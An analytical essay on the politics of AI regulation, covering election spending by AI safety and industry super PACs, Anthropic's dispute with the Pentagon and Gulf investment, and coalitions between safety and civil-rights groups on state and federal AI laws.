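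Politico also described an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation scientist and well-known effective altruist, sent a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft was unfinished. The email is a small example of what Weyl objected to, experts working out policy among themselves before the public can see it. But lobbyists of every kind circulate unpublished drafts, and Alstott was showing his to one of the public-interest movement's main donors.

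### Bankman-Fried's donations in 2022

Bankman-Fried brought effective altruist money into American elections on a large scale. He was the main donor to Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them). It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary in Oregon, which he lost. Flynn had worked on AI governance at Bostrom's institute and campaigned on preventing pandemics.

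That spending was open, but prosecutors said Bankman-Fried also used FTX customers' money for political gifts and made some of them in colleagues' names, so that he could support both parties without voters knowing. Two of those colleagues, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to campaign-finance offences. Hiding donors behind other people's names defeats the purpose of disclosure laws, which is to let voters see who is trying to persuade them. This is the clearest case of people connected with effective altruism breaking election law. It doesn't show that altruism was the motive, because Bankman-Fried also wanted favourable rules for his cryptocurrency business.

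### The Public First network

The 2026 elections drew many more donors. In August 2025 investors and an OpenAI executive launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. It consists of the non-profit Public First Action and three super PACs. One is called Public First, Jobs and Democracy is for Democratic candidates, and Defending Our Values is for Republican ones.

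Anthropic gave the non-profit Public First $20 million in February 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would use the money to back candidates. In April, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, in the AI politics publication Transformer, reported that Anthropic had restricted the gift to public education, so it could not be used to back candidates. Transformer learned of the restriction only after asking whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the press in the intervening two months. The mistake probably helped them, since politicians who expected Anthropic to pay for advertisements had less reason to fear Leading the Future.

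The restriction also limits less than it seems to. A non-profit of this type must usually keep electoral work below half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $20 million on education, it may spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections. "Education" is also a broad category. In one advertisement, Public First Action told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to telephone him about AI safeguards, but didn't tell them how to vote. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, and this time it stated the restriction in the announcement.

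The funders of the electoral work are harder to identify. Super PACs must name their donors, but when a non-profit gives to one, the super PAC has to name only the non-profit. According to a calculation in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs in this way by April. None of that money could have come from Anthropic, so voters cannot identify its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the organisation had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, of which Anthropic's share was still $20 million. The public can identify few of the people who gave the rest.

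Some donors gave openly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike of Anthropic and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported a personal gift from Amodei in May, which the super PAC was free to spend on elections. Cohen told Transformer that hiding some donors "seems pretty standard".

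He was right about Washington, but Public First lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policies. Its industry-backed opponent, Leading the Future, named all the donors to its main super PAC, though it also funds a non-profit, Build American AI, that keeps its donors secret. Public First might have lost some gifts by naming its donors, and it chose to keep the gifts. That choice is evidence of how much priority it gives one democratic norm, but not evidence that it broke the law.

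The public-interest movement has reasons to protect donors' names. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists because exposure would have put members in danger, and civil-liberties groups have defended anonymous giving since. An AI researcher who donates might reasonably fear retaliation from an employer or an administration. But Public First's hidden donors were paying to influence how other people voted, which is different from joining an association, as the NAACP's members had done.

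### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The two networks' most expensive contest was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The breakdown by committee comes from *AI Factions*, an earlier edition of Gage's guide.

| Committee | Main source of money | Spending on Bores |
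|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network | $15.0 million for |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple | $3.4 million for |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | $2.5 million for |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | $0.4 million for |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $8.2 million against |

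Bores's supporters spent $21.3 million, 2.6 times as much as his opponents. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives that figure as the total spent for and against him, but the committees' separate figures show that all of it was spent supporting him.

Bores lost by 35% to 39% to Micah Lasher, who had about $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher had made the safety money an issue. In a debate, he accused Bores of complaining about one AI company's millions while keeping quiet about Anthropic and a "crypto billionaire" (Fortune, 2026). On election night he told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

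If the two candidates would have voted alike on AI, spending $21.3 million to choose between them is odd. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them that regulating AI without the industry would make them targets, and Public First was promising to protect them if they did. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" in remarks that Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, has reproduced.

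The safety donors can fairly say that Leading the Future started the fight, and that a legislator shouldn't lose a seat for writing a popular law. But they responded by giving a few very rich people even more influence in Manhattan. Both sides would fail Kolodny's test of whether citizens have an equal opportunity to influence decisions. A government accountability group also said that Dream NYC's close ties to Bores's campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

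### Candidates' records on rights

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it said the group would work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities: transparency about AI models, a strong federal framework that would not replace state laws with weaker rules, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. None of these priorities concerns voting or civil rights.

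The network seems to have chosen candidates without regard to their records on those subjects. It backed Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who wrote an early state bill on frontier AI and has spent much of his career on gay and transgender rights. It also backed Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, who had voted in the Senate against federal protection for same-sex marriage. She had also announced that she would object to counting some of the votes from the 2020 presidential election, but changed her mind after the attack on the Capitol. Reuters mentioned a more relevant qualification, her opposition to an effort to bar states from passing AI laws.

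By July, the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans, according to the tracker Citation Needed. These totals give a misleading impression of balance, because about $15 million of the Democratic spending supported Bores, leaving roughly $600,000 for all other Democrats. Even a Transformer reader who objected to funding "MAGA conservatives" did so on the grounds that they had no real commitment to AI safety, and did not mention elections or rights.

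A single-issue group has a good reason to work this way, because AI laws need votes from both parties, and a group that also demanded the right position on voting rights would immediately lose most Republicans. AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, made the same choice in 2022, when it endorsed dozens of Republicans who had voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election and defended itself by saying that it judged candidates on one issue. Many public-interest organisations never face this choice. Tax law forbids charities to endorse candidates, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has a policy of avoiding endorsements.

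So the endorsements are good evidence that the network does not require a commitment to democracy from the candidates it supports. This fits the weakest version of the claim, about priorities, and is compatible with the middle one. The endorsements are weaker evidence about individual donors, some of whom may have voted against politicians their own money helped.

### The November results

Safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million on federal candidates in 2026, and the industry's committees spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's post-election count. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Both totals leave out a lot. Gage's figures come from a Transformer database that covers spending for or against candidates in federal elections (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). It does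 not cover state races or the educational advertising that Anthropic's $40 million can buy. Meta's political network had raised more than $110 million by September, more than any other, and had barely begun to spend it on federal candidates.

Safety and populist donors outspent their opponents by about 1.6 to 1 in direct spending on congressional races. This does not mean that the safety side is richer than the industry, but these donors can no longer describe themselves simply as the side resisting big money.

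Four Democrats whom Public First supported in November won, including Wiener. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, including Scott Singer in Florida, whose Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz, had Leading the Future's support. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it entered. The populist committees Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the best record. All 11 candidates they opposed lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Nobody can tell how much any of these groups' spending affected the results.

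The populists and the safety donors also spent their money differently. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together tried to make AI-industry money a political liability by defeating politicians who benefited from it. By July, Public First had spent less than $100,000 opposing candidates. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reserves its harshest language, "corporate supremacist", for super PACs that punish candidates who oppose a company's preferred rules. Leading the Future fits that description better than Public First does. But the public-interest movement has never agreed about the law that allows such spending. Public Citizen wants to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that let corporations spend freely on elections, while the ACLU supported the winning side.

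### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a much more expensive test. The two had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI, for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

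In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published the day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused to add mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons to Anthropic's contracts with the department. He wrote that the contracts had never included either use. According to Amodei, the department had threatened to stop using Claude, label the company a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards against these uses. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

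He gave different arguments for his two exceptions. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and objected to it even where it is legal. The government does not need a warrant to buy records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. This exception limits what Anthropic will help to do in order to protect people's liberties. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly that today's AI is too unreliable to control them and that proper oversight does not exist. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make them more reliable.

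The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting either thing. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. This only partly answered Amodei, whose main example was a kind of surveillance that current law allows. Parnell also argued, in a statement that Common Dreams reproduced, that no company should "dictate the terms" of military decisions. Hegseth made the same argument when he appealed to the authority of an elected president.

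This argument has some force when only a few companies can supply the best AI, because their terms of use then start to work like laws that nobody voted for. But turning down a military contract does not give a company control of the armed forces, and Amodei did not claim a right to such control. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch without disrupting military operations.

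The government then went beyond ending the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March that it affected only work done directly under the department's contracts. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute, promised to supply the armed forces at nominal cost during the changeover, and said Anthropic would go to court.

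Because the department had relied on two supply-chain laws, Anthropic had to bring two cases, and they ended differently:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim".
- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported, the majority found "ample support" for it, and Anthropic was considering its options.

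The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court considered a financial risk to one company a smaller concern than having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

### What the civil-liberties groups said

Some of the public-interest movement's best-known organisations took Anthropic's side. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed a brief in Washington in March. In their announcement, ACLU lawyer Patrick Toomey called the company's advocacy of limits on surveillance "laudable". Tech Policy Press's guide to the filings notes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined a separate brief with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the libertarian Cato Institute.

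Their support had limits. After the California ruling, EFF (2026) wrote that it did not consider Anthropic "morally unimpeachable", and that Anthropic and other companies might still allow some surveillance under certain conditions. It objected to a system in which a few powerful people at the military and an AI company decide everyone's privacy in closed negotiations. All three groups wanted Congress to act, and the ACLU and CDT supported the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

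EFF distinguishes a company's values from the rule of law. Amodei or a new chief executive could change Anthropic's position next year, and Americans would have no legal grounds to object. A statute would bind Anthropic, its competitors and the Pentagon.

Anthropic has put little of its political effort into such a statute, although it was willing to lose a contract over domestic surveillance. It announced its first gift to Public First Action two weeks before the refusal, and limits on government surveillance were not among the four priorities. They were still missing in July, almost five months into the dispute, when Anthropic explained what its second $20 million was for. The laws it paid others to promote were about dangerous models and American leadership in AI.

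On surveillance, Anthropic's refusal comes closer to a core commitment than anything else a company or donor from the AI safety world has done in public. Anthropic kept to its stated limit both when the government threatened to punish it and after the punishment came. Anthropic also had commercial motives, but they do not explain the refusal well. A reputation for principle may please customers and help recruit engineers, but nobody could have counted on those gains outweighing a ban that reached every defence contractor.

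The commitment is also limited to people inside the United States, which would trouble any group that starts from human rights instead of the American constitution. Amodei said Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He also said the company has "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences".

The wider safety community cannot take credit for Anthropic's refusal either. The company's leaders made that decision, and some of them deny being effective altruists. Effective altruists and alignment researchers work at several AI companies, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government moved against Anthropic.

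### Investment from the Gulf

Anthropic's leaders compromised more when the pressure came from competitors. In 2024, when FTX's administrators were selling its stake in Anthropic, the company ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but an Abu Dhabi fund bought the largest share of the stake. In July 2025 Wired published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Hereditary rulers govern both countries, and neither allows political parties.

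Amodei admitted in the memo that the decision would probably enrich dictators, and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without money from the region. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led another in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

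The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic must never help a government spy on its citizens, which Nozick would call a side-constraint, but may enrich an autocrat when the benefit is large enough to outweigh the harm. Amodei still opposed building large training centres in the Gulf, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over the means of producing AI. He also acknowledged that investors could gain influence without asking for it, since a company that expects to need their money next year has a reason not to offend them.

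Public-interest organisations have also taken money they should have refused. In 2012 Human Rights Watch accepted $470,000 from a Saudi businessman on condition that none of it fund work on gay rights in the Middle East and North Africa. It returned the money in 2020 and called the decision to accept it deeply regrettable. Anthropic has kept its Gulf investors and defends taking their money. Unlike Human Rights Watch, it has to raise billions of dollars to compete with companies that also take Gulf money, though it chose to compete with them.

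## Joint campaigns on AI laws

The civil-liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court only had to agree that the government had no right to punish the company. They did not have to share its philosophy or even trust it. Civil-rights and AI safety groups have campaigned together on similar terms, to pass AI laws and to stop Congress from abolishing them.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on why

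The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on a particular policy among people who disagree about the principles behind it. For example, three judges may all find a police search illegal but disagree about what privacy is for. When UNESCO consulted thinkers from many traditions about human rights in the 1940s, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on a list of rights but not on the reasons for them.

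Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed this kind of agreement for people who work on AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, at least in the time available, and both sides must face a practical problem that needs action soon. The two groups can then put the theoretical argument aside, choose a specific policy that each supports for its own reasons, and lobby for it together. Stix and Maas expected legislators to listen if the field was united, and otherwise to treat it as a set of interest groups.

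One of their examples is a law against hidden systems that shape what citizens see and believe. Someone concerned with present harms might support it because companies manipulate their users, and a longtermist because a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent. Their historical evidence is weaker. They credit scientists who agreed on clear policy goals with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and blame a public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 for a missed opportunity. However, the missile scientists largely agreed about the danger, so their success is little evidence that partners who disagree about the danger can work together.

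Stix and Maas admit that these agreements have serious limits. The partners may not know where their agreement ends until it suddenly breaks down. Acting early can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And if the partners agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", they have stopped arguing about principles without gaining a policy. Stix and Maas therefore want such agreements to stay close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

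They also thought many of the differences between the two groups were exaggerated. They did not discuss what happens if one partner would give up the other's core commitment for a good enough offer. If so, the reasons both sides agreed to ignore matter again as soon as somebody makes that offer.

### The fight against federal preemption

Federal preemption is when a national law or order displaces state laws, in this case those on AI. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. More than 100 organisations signed a letter against it, reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which both lobby for AI safety laws, signed alongside the Leadership Conference, CDT, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and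 Gebru's research institute. The signatories expected to disagree about other parts of the bill, but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united". They warned of unfair rents, civil-rights violations and biological weapons.

Separate campaigns against the moratorium reached different audiences. Common Sense Media (2025) announced that it was leading 77 groups in one campaign with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. In June the Leadership Conference sent senators a letter from more than 50 civil-rights organisations, including the NAACP and Color of Change, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

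The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list published by opponents of the moratorium, shows how varied their reasons were. The National Fair Housing Alliance feared that companies would experiment on consumers who had no way to seek redress. The Teamsters called the moratorium a disaster for working people, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies objected that it would override laws against pornographic deepfakes. Amodei thought AI was advancing too fast for ten years without state or federal rules. Encode, despite its work on catastrophic risk, talked about deepfakes and scams.

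On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Blackburn had negotiated a compromise that would have spared some child safety laws, but she abandoned it and co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

This campaign met both of Stix and Maas's conditions, and its demand was too specific to misunderstand. The agreement behind it was also about as easy to reach as such agreements can be. As Anton Leicht points out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, a ten-year moratorium is simple to unite against because it blocks everyone's favourite idea. The partners could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what Congress should do instead.

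When Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn, more than 200 organisations signed a new letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, both safety groups, signed it, as did the AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute, two of the safety community's sharpest critics. EFF sent its own letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised state legislators, and its *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent among them. Republican leaders dropped the measure in December.

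President Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how EPIC contested each later step, including a March White House plan for national legislation and a statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission in July that parts of Colorado's law on AI discrimination were invalid. By then Colorado had replaced that law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on the challenges to the original.

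The order affected state bills even without a court ruling. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Missouri's AI liability bill met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding, and that bills on the most advanced models stalled or changed in Nebraska, Florida and Utah. Child-safety bills kept moving because the order exempted them, which gives child-safety groups less reason to help their coalition partners defend other AI bills.

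In 2026 the argument moved to Congress, where proposals for preemption became steadily narrower.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, 2025 | AI laws in general | Republicans dropped it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Discussion draft |
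| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Proposed by its Democratic sponsor |

The coalition can claim some credit for this, but nobody can say how much the letters achieved, because Democrats had won the House by November and a summer of incidents involving AI agents had made regulation more urgent.

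### Safety laws in California and New York

The partners have to agree on more to pass a law than to block one. Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down.

The bill's three sponsors had different interests. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted protection against catastrophe. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that campaigns against concentrated economic power, wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments of defendants, often made by software. Because it started with civil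 rights and took up catastrophic risk later, it doesn't fit neatly into either movement.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Mozilla, which funds the public-interest movement, joined two developers of open models in warning that it could harm open-source AI. Newsom vetoed it that September, under heavy industry pressure. He objected that it covered expensive models whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. A civil-rights lawyer might make the same objection, since a cheap hiring program can unfairly reject thousands of applicants.

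SB 1047 was partly an exchange of favours, as its provision for the CalCompute computing cluster shows. In such an exchange, each group supports the whole bill to get its own clause, whereas in an incompletely theorized agreement everyone supports the same measure for different reasons. Clauses included as favours are easy to cut, or to pass without money. Wiener's milder 2025 bill, SB 53, still included CalCompute, but the cluster could go ahead only if legislators later funded it.

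Encode, the Secure AI Project and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply by publishing a document with almost no substance, and he gives Elon Musk's xAI as an example. He still thinks a light law was the right way to start. As Stix and Maas advised, the bill's supporters had agreed on a concrete measure, though it was modest.

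SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If a hiring program turned away 100,000 qualified women, SB 53 would not require the company to report it, even though each woman would have a serious complaint. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill from California's unions that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The safety groups did not cause that veto, but anyone who had hoped a safety law would make it easier to pass protections for workers had reason to be disappointed.

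New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safety groups supported it, and so did more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on social media. The parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged because they had learned to distrust technology companies' promises, although it would not have covered most of the harms their own children had suffered. Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53 by removing the bar on releasing dangerous models and making the fines much smaller.

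### Two campaigns over OpenAI

The campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring had the same opponent and made similar legal arguments, but they remained separate. OpenAI was a charity that controlled a company, and in December 2024 it proposed to give the company much more independence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object, because the law requires charities to use their assets for their stated purpose.

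EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California non-profits, came from the public-interest side. Its leaders included the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. The coalition wanted the attorney general to value the charity's assets and put them under the control of independent non-profits. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when the conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross into a commercial company created two large health foundations.

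Not For Private Gain, an open letter from April 2025, was closer to the safety community. Its organisers included a former OpenAI adviser and staff of Encode. Geoffrey Hinton and several former OpenAI employees signed it. The signatories wanted OpenAI's charity to stay in control of the company, because OpenAI had promised to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity and investors would have no duty to put that promise first.

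Both groups could demand that the attorneys general intervene, but they wanted different remedies. EyesOnOpenAI focused mainly on who would own the charity's wealth, and Not For Private Gain on who would control the technology. An independent foundation with billions of dollars but no say over OpenAI would have given the community groups much of what they wanted, but the safety campaigners very little.

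In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised plan, under which the charity received about 26% of the company and appoints its board. On safety questions, directors must consider the charity's mission and not the shareholders' profits. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the community groups did not get the independence they had asked for. The settlement was closer, at least on paper, to the safety campaign's demands than to theirs.

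OpenAI may have done more than anyone to unite its critics by subpoenaing several of them, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, in its lawsuit with Musk to find out whether Musk had funded them. Its critics had also begun to cooperate on their own. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had jointly published a collection of documents about OpenAI's conduct.

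### State civil-rights laws as a bargaining chip

The Great American AI Act tested the coalition against preemption because it included much of what one side wanted. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a draft in June 2026. It would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

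What counts as regulating development is not obvious. Bullock explains that courts often look at what a law does as well as what it says. In a case about California's rules for slaughterhouses, the Supreme Court treated a ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses about how to operate. By the same reasoning, if a developer could obey a state's ban on biased hiring software only by retraining its model, a court might treat the ban as a rule about development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's rewrite of its AI discrimination law.

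Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference criticised the draft at a press conference that ARI organised. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," she said (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). The law professor Zephyr Teachout called preemption illegitimate "as a democratic matter" because it would stop people from governing themselves. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft traded away laws on civil rights, child safety and consumer protection "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

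The safety groups also rejected the offer, even though it would have given them something in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed it because of preemption. Brad Carson, who leads both ARI and the Public First network, called preemption a "generational mistake".

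These groups refused a federal safety law that included much of what they had campaigned for, which is good evidence that they were reliable allies. It is weaker evidence that they valued civil-rights laws for their own sake, because preemption would also have blocked future state laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", says this is by far his more important reason for opposing the draft. He would accept a "one-to-one" exchange in which Congress preempted only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with stronger federal ones, and he expects most of the safety community would too.

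A one-to-one exchange would leave state civil-rights laws alone, so civil-rights groups would have little reason to call it a betrayal. They might still lose support, because safety groups that already had their federal law would have less reason to help the next time Congress threatened state anti-discrimination laws. A federal bill that displaced those laws but left states free to pass stronger safety laws would better test safety groups' commitment to civil rights, but no major proposal has taken that form.

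Leicht recommended the kind of trade that civil-rights groups fear. Writing before the 2026 elections, he argued roughly as follows:

1. As AI becomes a bigger political issue, voters will care mostly about jobs and children.
2. Unions and child-safety groups will have little reason to fight for rules on extreme risks, so legislators will cut those rules first when they need a compromise.
3. Super PACs such as Leading the Future will single out safety groups, because few voters will defend them.
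4. Safety groups should therefore make a deal with the industry early, exchanging fairly broad preemption for a narrow but strong federal safety law.

He thought the deal should leave out "the standard current-harms-language", because more protections would make it less attractive to the industry. He also recommended negotiating in private. Safety groups that depended on their coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal.

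Leicht did not argue against civil rights, and he admitted that safety groups would lose some allies by making a deal. He treated state laws that protect other people as something to bargain with, much as unions and business groups do in ordinary politics. The secrecy is worse for a coalition than the bargain, because a civil-rights group cannot tell that its partner has changed sides if the partner voices reservations it doesn't hold. His essay is evidence for the middle version of the claim, but only about one writer on AI policy. What ARI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI did in June is evidence against it.

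Some of Leicht's predictions have also held up poorly. Leading the Future did not drive safety groups out of Congress, and by November the leading House bill addressed extreme risks and would let stronger state laws stand. But none of these bills has become law, and his warning that legislators would prefer more popular causes may still prove right.

In September 2026, safety groups and public-interest groups sent the Senate a joint letter asking for an AI law with binding safety standards set by the government, independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed with Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports. The groups also listed whistleblower protections and child safety as subjects for Congress,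 but did not list discrimination. The Leadership Conference, EPIC, CDT and EFF did not sign.

A list of signatures does not show who refused to sign and who was never invited. The letter was about advanced AI, and its demand that states keep the power to go further would also help protect their civil-rights laws. Still, the organisations left out discrimination when they described the law they wanted, although they had listed it prominently when trying to stop another law.

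Much now depends on the wording of Trahan's revised bill. If a federal law displaces only weaker state laws, somebody has to decide which laws are weaker. For example, a state could require fewer audits than Congress but let people sue if they were unfairly refused a loan. The FRONTIER Act has clauses that preserve general laws and rules for those who use AI, but Broadband Breakfast asks whether they would still protect civil-rights law if courts defined developers broadly. EPIC's lawyers and the safety groups may well disagree about that.

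### Children's safety and privacy

The dispute over checking users' ages, one of the hardest, divides the public-interest movement itself. Gage reports that Encode and Design It For Us side with Fairplay, and that all three also want to give platforms a legal duty of care towards children. EFF, CDT and Fight for the Future oppose the Kids Online Safety Act, the best-known bill with such a duty, because they expect it to endanger privacy and free expression. Yet all six groups had opposed preemption in the defence bill.

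Both sides are defending rights, so believing in civil rights does not settle which of the dangers they point to matters more. Parents whose child died after a chatbot encouraged self-harm can reasonably say that the child had a right to protection. But a website cannot know which users are children without checking the adults too, and a gay teenager with hostile parents may need to read about sexuality without identifying himself. A platform that fears lawsuits may also remove lawful information that some official considers harmful.

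Encode therefore disagrees with EFF here as part of the child-safety movement, alongside Fairplay. If Encode's position showed a weak commitment to rights, Fairplay's would too. Groups also change partners from issue to issue. Americans for Prosperity is CDT's ally against age verification, but it led a coalition letter (Americans for Prosperity, 2026) supporting temporary federal preemption, which CDT opposes.

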